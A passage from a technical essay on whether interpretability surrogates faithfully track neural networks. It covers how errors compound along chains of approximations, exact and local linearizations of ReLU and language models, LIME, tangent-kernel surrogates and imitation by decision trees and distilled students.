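$$D(M\,\|\,M'') = D(M\,\|\,M') + \sum_n M(n)\,\ln\frac{M'(n)}{M''(n)}.$$

The second term sums the same log ratios as the error of the second step, but weights them by $M(n)$ instead of $M'(n)$. The sum is 1.30 with the weights from $M$ and 0.39 with those from $M'$. Most of the difference comes from temperatures of 3 and above, which $M''$ makes roughly 76 to 100 times less likely than $M'$ does. These temperatures get little weight in the error of the second step because $M'$ gives them a probability of only 7%, whereas $M$ gives them 24%.

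The gap between the sum of the steps and the whole has no upper limit. A case with two possible next tokens shows why. Suppose the original gives one of them a probability of 1%, the surrogate gives it 0.01%, and the explanation gives it $10^{-100}$. The steps cost 0.036 and 0.022, which look negligible, but the overall divergence is 2.25. If the three probabilities are $p$, $q$ and $s$, the costs are roughly

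$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}, \qquad q\ln\frac{q}{s}, \qquad p\ln\frac{p}{s}.$$

As $s$ shrinks, the error of the whole chain grows $p/q$ times as fast as the error of the second step. The first step's error grows only with the logarithm of $p/q$. If $p$ is small and $q$ is far smaller, the error of each step can be kept as small as we like while the error of the whole chain grows without limit.

Rischel and Weichwald prove the general result by a different construction. They start with three distributions over the positive whole numbers, with probabilities that fall as $1/x^2$, $1/x^3$ and $1/2^x$. Each step has a finite error, but the overall error is infinite because it contains the sum of $1/x$, which grows without limit. They then blend the distributions to make the error of both steps as small as they want, and cut off the tail to get a finite case in which the overall error is as large as they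 want.

### Measures that restore the bound

Their own measure of error uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon distance never exceeds 1. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, and a probability can be at most twice that average, so a tiny value in one distribution cannot make the distance arbitrarily large. The squared distance measures how much a single sample reveals about which of two equally likely distributions it came from. Rischel and Weichwald define the error of a simplification as the largest distance over all interventions in the simpler model, and prove that the error of a chain is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. In the air conditioner example,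 the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is below their sum of 0.42.

The Jensen–Shannon distance is safer in this way, but it barely reflects how small a small probability is. In the two-token example, the original produces the token once in a hundred times and the explanation implies that it never occurs, yet the overall distance is only 0.07. For someone looking for rare but dangerous outputs, the KL divergence of 2.25 is a more useful warning. It has to be calculated by comparing the original and the explanation directly, because adding up the steps would have given only 0.06.

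Méloux and colleagues prove a similar bound for errors averaged over interventions, which are easier to estimate than the worst case. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For a detailed model $A$, an intermediate model $B$ and a simple model $C$,

$$\mathrm{error}(A,C) \le \mathrm{error}(A,B) + \mathrm{error}(B,C).$$

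The bound assumes that the interventions sampled at the three levels are compatible. In one version of the test, the experimenter draws an intervention on $C$, then a matching one on $B$, then one on $A$ that matches the one on $B$. This procedure must produce the same distribution of interventions on $A$ as a direct test of $C$ against $A$. It does if all sampling is uniform and every high-level value corresponds to equally many lower-level values. Sparse features probably don't meet that condition, because far more internal states correspond to "off" than to "on". There may be other ways to satisfy the assumption, but researchers would have to plan the tests of both links together, and separately published scores are unlikely to satisfy it.

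Méloux and colleagues also extend the result to KL divergence, with an extra term. If the log ratio between the second and third distributions never exceeds $\alpha$ in size, this term is at most $2\alpha$ times the total variation distance between the first and second. They conclude that a chain of well-controlled steps is also well controlled. That is true when $\alpha$ is small, but small step errors do not guarantee a small $\alpha$. For the air conditioners, $\alpha$ is about 4.6 and the bound on the total is 2.6. In the two-token example, $\alpha$ is about 221.

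An explanation may have a low overall error only because it contains very little information. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, point out that a model that collapses everything into a single value always has zero error, because it makes no prediction that could be wrong. They suggest adding a penalty for lost information. In their example, they remove the stress variable from a model of stress, smoking and cancer. The simplified model predicts the effect of smoking perfectly, so its error is zero, but its information loss is 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarly, describing a feature as "responds to text" could be accurate at every step of the chain but too vague to be useful.

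### Testing one arrow at a time

Besides the steps from one model to a simpler one, a causal explanation has steps within a single model, such as "this feature activates that one, which raises the probability of this answer". *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) studies four measures of abstraction error. All four obey the triangle inequality across models, so the error of the whole chain is at most the sum of the errors at each step. None of them gives such a bound for the causal steps within a model, where the effect of $X$ on $Z$ can be wrong even if the effects of $X$ on $Y$ and of $Y$ on $Z$ are exactly right.

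For example, suppose that in the original model, $X$ is a coin flip, $Y$ copies $X$, and $Z$ is 1 if $X$ and $Y$ differ. The explanation leaves out the direct route from $X$ to $Z$, so in it $Y$ copies $X$, and $Z$ is a coin flip whatever $Y$ is. If an experimenter sets $X$, $Y$ copies it in both models. If the experimenter sets $Y$, $X$ is still random in the original, so $Z$ is 1 half the time, as the explanation predicts. Each step therefore has zero error when tested separately. But when the experimenter sets $X$, $Z$ is always 0 in the original, while the explanation predicts 1 half the time.

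Direct routes like this are normal in a transformer, because whatever an early layer writes to the residual stream is available to every later layer. So whole paths through a graph still need testing even if every arrow has passed its own test.

Zennaro and colleagues also show that correct results for single interventions do not guarantee correct results for joint ones. For example, suppose two components back each other up. An explanation that claims neither matters passes if an experimenter ablates only one of them, but fails if the experimenter ablates both.

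As a result, one can't work out the error for a combined intervention from the errors of its parts, so a full test has to cover every pair of non-overlapping groups of variables, one to change and one to observe. With ten variables, there are 57,002 such pairs. A smaller set of tests can work better for a particular use. In a simulation of how the environment affects lung cancer, the target for one setting was a cancer rate of 44.5%. Choosing an abstraction by its worst error over a broad set of interventions gave 19.4%, while choosing by a narrower, more relevant set gave 56.3%, which was closer. But the error on the narrow set doesn't measure how accurate the abstraction is for the interventions left out.

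### Why two good correlations can make a poor one

Some fidelity scores are correlations. Suppose the surrogate's attributions correlate at 0.8 with the original's, and the explanation's correlate at 0.8 with the surrogate's. The correlation between the explanation's attributions and the original's could then be as low as 0.28.

To see why, rescale all three sets of attributions to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call them $a$ for the original, $b$ for the surrogate and $c$ for the explanation. Each of $a$ and $c$ splits into a part that follows $b$ and a leftover that is uncorrelated with $b$:

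$$a = r_1 b + \sqrt{1-r_1^2}\;u, \qquad c = r_2 b + \sqrt{1-r_2^2}\;w,$$

where $u$ and $w$ also have variance 1. The correlation between $a$ and $c$ is then

$$r_{ac} = r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}\;r_{uw}.$$

The two tests say nothing about $r_{uw}$, the correlation between the leftovers, which can be anything from −1 to 1. In the worst case it is −1, and

$$r_{ac} \ge r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} = 0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28.$$

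If the errors in the two steps are unrelated, the agreement between the explanation and the original is 0.64. Agreement is lowest when the original relies on something that the surrogate leaves out and the explanation gives it the wrong sign.

The guarantee disappears quickly. The lower limit is −0.02 for two links of 0.7 and −0.35 for three links of 0.8, so in both cases the explanation need not correlate positively with the original. To guarantee 0.8 across two equally good links, each needs a correlation of about 0.95. Squared correlations look even worse, since two links with $r^2 = 0.64$ guarantee only $r^2 = 0.08$. The same limits apply to cosine similarity, which is correlation without subtracting the mean.

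Squared errors are less misleading, but they don't add up directly either. Suppose each of two steps leaves 4% of the variance unexplained, with both errors divided by the same variance. The triangle inequality applies to the square roots of these fractions, which are 0.2 each, so the square root of the overall fraction is at most 0.4. The overall fraction could therefore be as high as 16%, twice the sum of the two percentages.

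### How errors grow from layer to layer

A surrogate that replaces many layers is itself a chain, because each layer's output becomes the next layer's input. Let $F_\ell$ be layer $\ell$ of the original and $G_\ell$ the layer that replaces it. Starting from the same input, the original produces $h_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ and the surrogate produces $\hat h_\ell = G_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})$. Write $\delta_\ell$ for the distance between $h_\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$. The triangle inequality gives

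$$\delta_\ell \le \underbrace{\|G_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1})\|}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{\|F_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\|}_{\text{old error, passed on}}.$$

Suppose the new error is at most $e$ at every layer, and each layer of the original stretches differences by a factor of at most $L$. Then $\delta_\ell \le e + L\,\delta_{\ell-1}$, and after $n$ layers

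$$\delta_n \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

The last layer's error counts once, the one before it counts $L$ times, and the first layer's error counts $L^{n-1}$ times. For $e = 0.01$ the bound is:

| Stretching factor $L$ | After 10 layers | After 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 |

If every layer shrinks differences, the error levels off however deep the network is, but even slight stretching makes the error bound useless in a deep network. Transformer layers can't be expected to shrink differences by default, because an existing error stays in the residual stream in full unless a later layer's output counteracts it.

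These figures are worst cases, reached only if all the errors push in the same direction. If the errors at ten layers were independent and pointed in random directions, the typical total at $L = 1$ would be about 0.03 instead of 0.10, so we can't use the bound to predict how a particular surrogate will behave. *Circuit Tracing* found that discrepancies compounded over later layers, which is better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

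Researchers usually train and score a replacement layer on the original's activations, so they measure $e$ at $h_{\ell-1}$. But the derivation requires the error at $\hat h_{\ell-1}$, the slightly wrong activation that the surrogate produces when it runs on its own outputs. That activation may be unlike anything in the training data, and the replacement layer may be less accurate on it.

Suppose the new error grows with the distance from the original's activations, so that it is at most $e + k\delta_{\ell-1}$. The recurrence becomes

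$$\delta_\ell \le e + (L+k)\,\delta_{\ell-1},$$

which has the same effect as more stretching. With $L = 1$ and $k = 0.2$, the bound after ten layers is 0.26 instead of 0.10, although every layer still has an error of at most 0.01 on the data used to train it.

The derivation can instead use the error on the original's activations, but then $L$ has to describe how much the surrogate's layers amplify differences between inputs, which again depends on how they behave away from their training data. Scoring each layer separately on clean activations measures neither quantity. To find out how far the errors grow, researchers have to run the whole surrogate, with each layer taking the previous surrogate layer's output, and compare the result with the original's.

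## When is a linear surrogate exact, and how far does the exactness reach?

Some linear surrogates are exact on the input they explain, so no error builds up from layer to layer. In a ReLU network, one linear formula is exact throughout a region of inputs. For a language model, one can compute a matrix that reproduces the output on a given prompt, but it generally fails on other prompts.

### Exact formulas for ReLU networks

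A ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons are on, all that remains is multiplying by fixed weights and adding, so the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take a network with two neurons:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Below 0, both neurons are off and $g(x) = 0$. Between 0 and 1, only the first neuron is on and $g(x) = x$. Above 1, both are on and $g(x) = 2 - x$. Each formula is exact on its own interval, but extending the one that holds at $x = 0.8$ past 1 would predict a rising output where the actual output falls.

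Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved the general version. Substituting each layer's formula into the next gives

$$F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat W x + \hat b),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\hat W$ and $\hat b$ depend only on which neurons are on. While the earlier neurons keep their states, the condition for a neuron to be on is a linear inequality in $x$. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a convex region with flat sides. Their method, OpenBox, uses $\hat W$ to explain the classification and the inequalities to explain why the input belongs to its region.

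The number of regions can be much smaller than the number of possible on/off patterns. A network with 22 hidden neurons could have $2^{22}$ patterns, about four million, but Chu and colleagues counted 266. Two image classifiers with ten hidden neurons each had 78 and 23 patterns out of a possible 1,024. Even in these small classifiers, only about half of the 600 test images sampled for each had exactly the same explanation as their nearest neighbour.

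Within a region, $\hat W$ gives the exact effect of any change to the input, but multiplying the layers together erases the intermediate steps.

### How far linear behaviour extends in large networks

Large networks have far more linear regions, so each may cover very little of the input space. But the approximation may stay accurate outside its region, because the slopes on either side of a boundary may be nearly equal. The practical question is how far the input can move before the linear prediction becomes noticeably wrong.

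Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how far the linear approximation holds for seven trained image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a vector. They added random noise to 1,000 photographs and compared the change in the vector with the change that the Jacobian predicted. They recorded the smallest amount of noise at which the mean squared size of the change was off by more than about 10% or the average cosine between the actual and predicted changes fell below 0.9.

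The linear prediction failed at a median of 0.05 to 0.31 gray levels, depending on the encoder. A gray level is one step on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, and rounding pixel values to whole steps introduces an error of about 0.29. In six of the seven encoders, the linear prediction therefore typically failed at a scale smaller than the rounding error. Even with a much looser tolerance of 50%, the medians were only 0.17 to 1.23 gray levels.

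The prediction failed even sooner in the direction where the Jacobian predicts the largest response. In four encoders, the median failure point there was at or below 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest amount tested. This is a problem for explanations, because the linear account fails first in the directions that seem to matter most.

One of the seven encoders, ResNet-50, is a ReLU network, so its response is exactly linear until the noise pushes the image out of its linear region. Its median failure point was between 0.12 and 0.16 gray levels, so at least some random directions had left that region by then. An exact formula for such a network is correct only for changes too small to see.

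### Rewriting a language model as a matrix

Most current language models use smoother functions than ReLU, along with attention and normalization, so they have no regions where they are exactly linear. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) gets an exact linear formula in another way. Each operation in these models has the form $A(x)\,x$, the input multiplied by a matrix that depends on it. If we run the model on one prompt and freeze every $A(x)$ at the value it took, only multiplications by fixed matrices remain.

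The freezing works slightly differently for each part of the model:

- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden keeps the vector as a variable and treats the size as a constant.
- Attention computes weights that determine how much each position contributes, and then takes a weighted sum. Golden freezes the weights.
- The MLPs contain gates, which are factors that scale a signal up or down. In the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, for instance, the second factor is the gate, and Golden freezes it.

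The result is one matrix for each token of the prompt. If $x_i^*$ is the vector for token $i$, the model's final vector is

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^* .$$

This exactness requires layers without added constants, as in many open models. For models of up to 14 billion parameters, Golden found a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double-precision arithmetic. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision, and included a compressed 70-billion-parameter model. The error shrinks with more precise arithmetic because the formula is an algebraic identity and the only error comes from rounding. These results confirm that the code is correct, but they are not evidence that the matrices describe how the model works, since the identity would also hold for a model with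 random weights.

Golden also reports that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gives a result far from the model's output. The Jacobian measures how the output changes, so this mismatch doesn't make it a worse description. Its product with the input equals the output only for functions that double when their input doubles. Normalization, for example, removes the effect of scale, so its output stays the same when its input doubles. The Jacobian correctly predicts no change, while the frozen version predicts that the output will double, even though it reproduces the original output exactly.

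For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the directions the matrices amplify most correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "most". Golden also took a matrix computed on "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into a middle layer while the model continued "Here is a painting of the". The model described a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as evidence that the matrix captures real semantic representations. That seems plausible, but the published test is a pilot with one example from each of three models. The matrices also tend to have very few important directions, so they send most inputs toward the same few outputs. The test may therefore show only that one of those directions represents the bridge.

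### Many matrices fit one output

Exactness at one point is weak evidence about mechanism because many matrices achieve it. If $A x^* = y^*$, then $(A + B) x^* = y^*$ for every matrix $B$ with $B x^* = 0$. A token vector in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 entries, so matching the output for one such vector imposes 3,072 conditions on a matrix with about 9.4 million entries.

Golden's matrices aren't chosen arbitrarily from this set, since they come from the model's weights. But the freezing rule involves a choice of what to freeze. Suppose a unit computes $x_1 x_2$, and on some input $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, so the output is 6. Freezing $x_2$ gives $3x_1$, which attributes everything to $x_1$, while freezing $x_1$ gives $2x_2$, which attributes everything to $x_2$. The mixture $1.5x_1 + x_2$ splits the credit equally, and all three expressions give exactly 6 on this input.

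The three formulas disagree once an input changes. If $x_1$ changes from 2 to 4, the true output is 12, and the formulas give 12, 6 and 9. If $x_2$ doubles instead, the first formula gives 6 and the second is right. Many language models have such products in their MLPs, where one signal multiplies another. Golden freezes one of the two signals and lets the other vary. Freezing the other signal instead would also reproduce the output perfectly, but it would attribute the output to a different set of weights.

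The choice matters even for a function of one variable. Take $f(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ at $x = 1$, where the output is 0.731. Freezing the gate gives a line through zero with slope 0.731. The true derivative also counts the change in the gate:

$$f'(1) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(1) + 1 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(1)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(1)\big) = 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928 .$$

Both lines are exact at $x = 1$, but they make different predictions elsewhere:

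| $x$ | True value | Frozen gate: $0.731x$ | Tangent: $0.731 + 0.928(x-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1.66 |

The tangent is far better for a small step, because the frozen slope captures only 79% of the true change, however small the step is. The frozen slope can also have the wrong sign. At $x = -2$ it is 0.119 but the true derivative is −0.091, so a small increase in $x$ lowers the output when the frozen line predicts a rise. But the frozen line is exactly right at $x = 0$, where the tangent is off by 0.197, so it can be better for estimating the effect of removing a signal entirely, at least in this one-variable case.

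A test that compared derivatives as well as outputs, as Olah proposes for transcoders, would reject the frozen slope here, but a test of outputs alone cannot. That limit also applies when testing a local replacement model, which is likewise exact only on its own prompt.

Golden acknowledges this limit, saying that a short distance away the matrix will be "extremely different". He adds that the limit may matter less for language models, because prompts are made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and no one needs to know what happens between two tokens. This is a fair reply to worries about tiny changes, but the natural experiment on a prompt is to swap one word for another, which is a large change. The swap changes the gates, normalization and attention weights, so one has to compute new matrices.

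### Linear models of single layers

Linear approximations seem to hold over a wider range of inputs when they cover one layer instead of the whole network. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, used ordinary Jacobians without freezing anything. They report that a layer's Jacobians at different activations are strongly correlated, and that linear models approximate single layers well across several language models. They computed each layer's Jacobian at an average activation and used it to plan activation changes that steer the model, for example away from toxic text.

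This result is compatible with Golden's. Small errors in each layer can become large over a whole network. The residual stream also carries each layer's input forward unchanged, so part of the layer's Jacobian is the same at every activation and some correlation is guaranteed. Finally, the steering method measures the actual activation at each layer and adjusts its correction, so it can succeed with an approximation too rough for an explanation.

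Another option is to use a single approximate matrix for many inputs. The Jacobian lens, which *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) credits to Gurnee and colleagues, averages the Jacobian between two layers over a large body of text. Researchers use the average to read out which words an activation makes more likely, and to edit the activation. However, averaging can hide effects that change sign. For $|x|$, the slope is −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so if both are equally common the average slope is 0, even though $x$ completely determines the output.

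### LIME and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's responses to changes in one input, doesn't need the network's weights or derivatives. The changes might be deleting words from a text or covering patches of an image. If $f(z_i)$ is the network's output for the altered copy $z_i$, LIME chooses the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_i \pi(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - w \cdot z_i - b\big)^2,$$

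usually with a penalty that keeps the number of nonzero weights small. The factor $\pi(z_i)$ is larger for copies closer to the original.

Whether a linear surrogate is exact depends on how far the copies spread from the input. As an example, we fit a line to the two-neuron network $g$ from earlier to explain its output at $x = 0.8$. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use three equally weighted points: the input itself and one copy at distance $r$ on each side. The table gives the slope of the best line and $R^2$, the share of the variance in the three outputs that the line explains.

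| Distance $r$ | Fitted slope | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2.0 | −0.20 | 0.25 |

Each line is the best fit to its own points, yet depending on $r$, the input appears to raise the output, have no effect on it or lower it. A narrow neighbourhood gives the slope at the input, while a wide one gives an average trend over a range where the network's slope varies. A LIME explanation therefore means little without the neighbourhood and some measure of fit. A low $R^2$ indicates that no single line describes the network over that range.

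Chu and colleagues compared LIME with OpenBox on their two ten-neuron image classifiers. LIME's linear models came fairly close to the network's predictions for telling ankle boots from bags, but were far off for coats and pullovers, which are harder to tell apart. Some of the probabilities LIME predicted fell outside the range from 0 to 1. LIME also gave less similar explanations for similar images than OpenBox did. OpenBox was certain to be more accurate because it computes the network's own formula, and it works only for piecewise linear networks whose weights are available. The comparison still shows that LIME can fit badly even on a very small network.

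A wide neighbourhood is sometimes more useful than a narrow one. Szymkowiak and colleagues found linear behaviour over a fraction of a gray level. LIME covers patches of an image, which changes the pixels by far more than that, so it almost certainly doesn't measure a local slope. But covering a patch is a more relevant test of whether the network relied on that patch than making a change too small to see.

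### Linearizing a network in its weights

All the surrogates so far are linear in the input or in activations. One can instead treat the network as a linear function of its weights $\theta$, near their trained values, and use this to trace a prediction back to training examples. Let $g(x) = \nabla_\theta F(x;\theta)$ be the gradient of an output with respect to the weights. If training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to raise the output on example $x'$, the weights change by $\eta\, g(x')$, and the output on another input $x$ changes by about

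$$\eta\; g(x) \cdot g(x').$$

The dot product $g(x) \cdot g(x')$ is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when learning from one example strongly affects the prediction on the other, so it measures how similarly the network treats the two. In theory, an infinitely wide network is equivalent to a model that predicts from these similarities alone. But unlike real networks, such networks don't learn new features, so researchers have to test whether the equivalence roughly holds for a network of ordinary size.

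Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, ran such a test. They computed a version of the kernel, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, from trained image and text classifiers. They then trained a linear model on the similarities, using the network's own training data. In this surrogate, the score for class $c$ is a sum over the $N$ training examples $x_i$:

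$$\text{score}_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( W_{c,i}\,\kappa(x, x_i) + \frac{b_c}{N} \Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the scaled kernel, and $W_{c,i}$ and $b_c$ are learned. Each term is the contribution of one training example. The contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's score, but they explain the network only as far as the two models agree.

Engel and colleagues argued that earlier studies had measured this agreement badly. Many had only checked that the surrogate was as accurate as the network, but two equally accurate models can fail on different inputs. Their main measure, Kendall's $\tau$, compares how the two models rank test inputs by the probability each assigns to the correct class. It is the share of input pairs that the models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, $\tau$ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88,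 so the models ordered 85% to 94% of pairs the same way. The surrogate's accuracy differed from the network's by at most 2.2 percentage points.

They also measured how often each surrogate made the same mistakes as the network, and a different surrogate sometimes scored best on this measure. For the text classifier BERT, their preferred kernel had the highest $\tau$, 0.81, and a shared-error score of 0.67, where 1 means identical errors. A kernel built only from the network's last layer had a $\tau$ of 0.52 but a shared-error score of 0.91. It is hard to say which surrogate is more faithful. Both also learned the same task from the same data as the network, so some of their agreement with it is probably due to all three performing the task well.

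Engel and colleagues got better results in a practical test. They added a yellow square to a tenth of a network's training images and changed those images' labels, so that the square would trigger a chosen answer. They flagged any test image for which at least three of the five most similar training images were poisoned. With their preferred kernel, this caught every poisoned test image with almost no false alarms, even though $\tau$ was only 0.57 on those images. Another kernel did nearly as well with a $\tau$ of 0.26. So a surrogate can detect a crude, known attack without closely tracking the network's outputs, which makes success at this task weak evidence of faithfulness.

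Engel and colleagues also found that, in the cases they examined, the prediction came from many small contributions, with no small group of training examples dominating. They concluded that showing only the few examples with the largest contributions, a common way to present such explanations, could mislead.

They acknowledge that the surrogate isn't guaranteed to reason the same way as the network. In their own tests, a related kernel surrogate failed to reproduce the network's behaviour under adversarial attacks, which are small input changes designed to cause errors. They also cite Vyas and colleagues (2022), who found that kernel surrogates do not improve with more data the way the networks do. Both findings suggest that a kernel computed from the trained network captures much of the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but misses part of how the network learns and fails.

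## Does a model trained to imitate, or chosen to stand in, share the original's reasons?

Most of the linear surrogates above are built from the network's own weights or derivatives. To build an imitator, researchers instead run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and train another model to reproduce them. This training rewards matching outputs, whatever the imitator bases them on, so the imitator may not share the original's reasons. The same concern applies when researchers study an existing open model in place of a closed one.

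### Decision trees that imitate a network

In 1996, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained network into a decision tree. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, because every split divides the data further. TREPAN can make more. To choose a split, it generates random inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and runs the network on them to get labels, until it has at least 1,000 examples. It grows the tree at the node $n$ with the highest value of

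$$f(n) = \mathrm{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n)\big),$$

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. The tree therefore grows where it has the most disagreements to correct. In the experiments it stopped at 15 internal nodes.

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
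| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate on all four tasks than trees that two standard algorithms learned directly from the data. They were also small, averaging 10 internal nodes for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for one standard algorithm's trees.

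Part of the agreement comes from both models being right. For a task with two classes, we can calculate how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeats. On promoters, the two models disagree on 14.3% of cases, and exactly one is right each time. The network's accuracy is 3 percentage points higher, so only the network is right in 8.65% of all cases, and only the tree is right in 5.65%. The network errs on 9.4% of cases, so both err on the remaining 3.75%. The tree therefore repeats only about 40% of the network's mistakes, compared with about 90% for heart disease. Someone using the promoter tree to find out why the network misclassified a sequence would usually find that the tree classifies it correctly.

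An average can also hide the part of the network that people most want to understand. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then a linear model to imitate it. The imitator captured 92% of the variance in the network's predictions. The network explained 87% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 78% for a linear model trained directly on the data and only 67% for the imitator. The network's advantage over the directly trained model therefore lies in the 8% that the imitator missed. In a second test, on California house prices, a linear imitator captured about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions for the middle of the income range but only 29% for the lowest-income tenth, which was left out of the training data.

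An imitator can agree with the original on almost every test input and still leave out an attribute the original relies on.

### What a guarantee of equality costs

*Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) points out that a decision tree can always match a given classifier on every example in a finite dataset, by overfitting if necessary. Guaranteeing a match on every possible input is much harder.

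*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an algorithm that converts a tree ensemble, which combines the votes of many decision trees, into the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every input. Finding this tree is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. Even checking whether a given tree always gives the same answers as a given ensemble is NP-hard.

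One can check whether two single trees agree by comparing their answers at every pair of leaves that the same input can reach. But an input to an ensemble reaches one leaf in every tree, so the number of leaf combinations multiplies with each added tree. Twenty trees with eight leaves each have $8^{20}$ combinations, about a billion billion, though many may be impossible.

One method can shrink an ensemble without changing its answers, and without listing every possible input. It prunes the ensemble, searches for an input on which the pruned and original versions disagree, adds that input as a constraint, and prunes again. Once the search proves that no such input is left, the two versions are guaranteed to give the same answer on every input. Variants that need less computation guarantee this only for plausible inputs, or only for plausible inputs where the original is confident, so they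 offer no guarantee on strange inputs, where an auditor may need it most.

Similar guarantees exist for some neural networks. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) proves that a network can be rewritten as a tree that gives the same output on every input. Each branch tests whether a ReLU neuron is on or off, and the method skips any test whose result follows from earlier ones. At each leaf, every neuron's state is known, so one linear formula gives the output, as in OpenBox. This is practical for small controllers, but a tree with a leaf for each linear region of a large network would be too big to read.

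*Distill n' Explain* (2023) bounds the error instead of eliminating it. It distills a graph neural network, which processes linked items such as the atoms in a molecule, into a simpler surrogate, and proves an upper limit on how unfaithful the surrogate's explanations can be to the original. An explanation is "faithful" here if weighting the items by their importance in the explanation leaves the original's prediction about the same, even after small changes to the items' features. The bound therefore concerns the original's outputs, not its intermediate steps.

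Even a surrogate whose outputs exactly match the original's may compute them differently. An ensemble reaches its answer by voting, but the single tree that replaces it has no voting step. An exact match does remove one of Cynthia Rudin's objections to surrogates, which is that an approximate surrogate adds a new source of error to a model that was already opaque.

### Students that disagree with their teachers

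Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it takes less computation to run and is easier to study. In 2021, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* showed that students often fail to match their teachers even when they are large enough to do so.

In the clearest cases, the student had exactly the same architecture as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible. With a small network that reads handwritten digits, the student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a larger network, on a task with 100 kinds of object, agreement stayed below 80% even after the researchers added 50,000 artificial images to the training data. The student also became less accurate as it matched the teacher more closely. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the highest agreement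 was 86%, and students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with this one almost as well.

The main cause of the poor match was that training failed to find weights that reproduced the teacher's outputs. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images used for training, and training more than sixteen times longer raised this to 83%. The student was then started from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training still ended at a poor match when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. Low agreement therefore doesn't show that the surrogate was too simple to represent the original.

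Later studies confirm the gap but differ on how much it matters for performance. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement always fell short of 100%, and that students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) studied language models and found a weak correlation between agreement and performance that was not statistically significant. The two papers measured different things, however. The language-model study compared the wording of teacher and student responses, and two models can write similar reasoning while computing their answers differently.

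### Comparing the circuits of teacher and student

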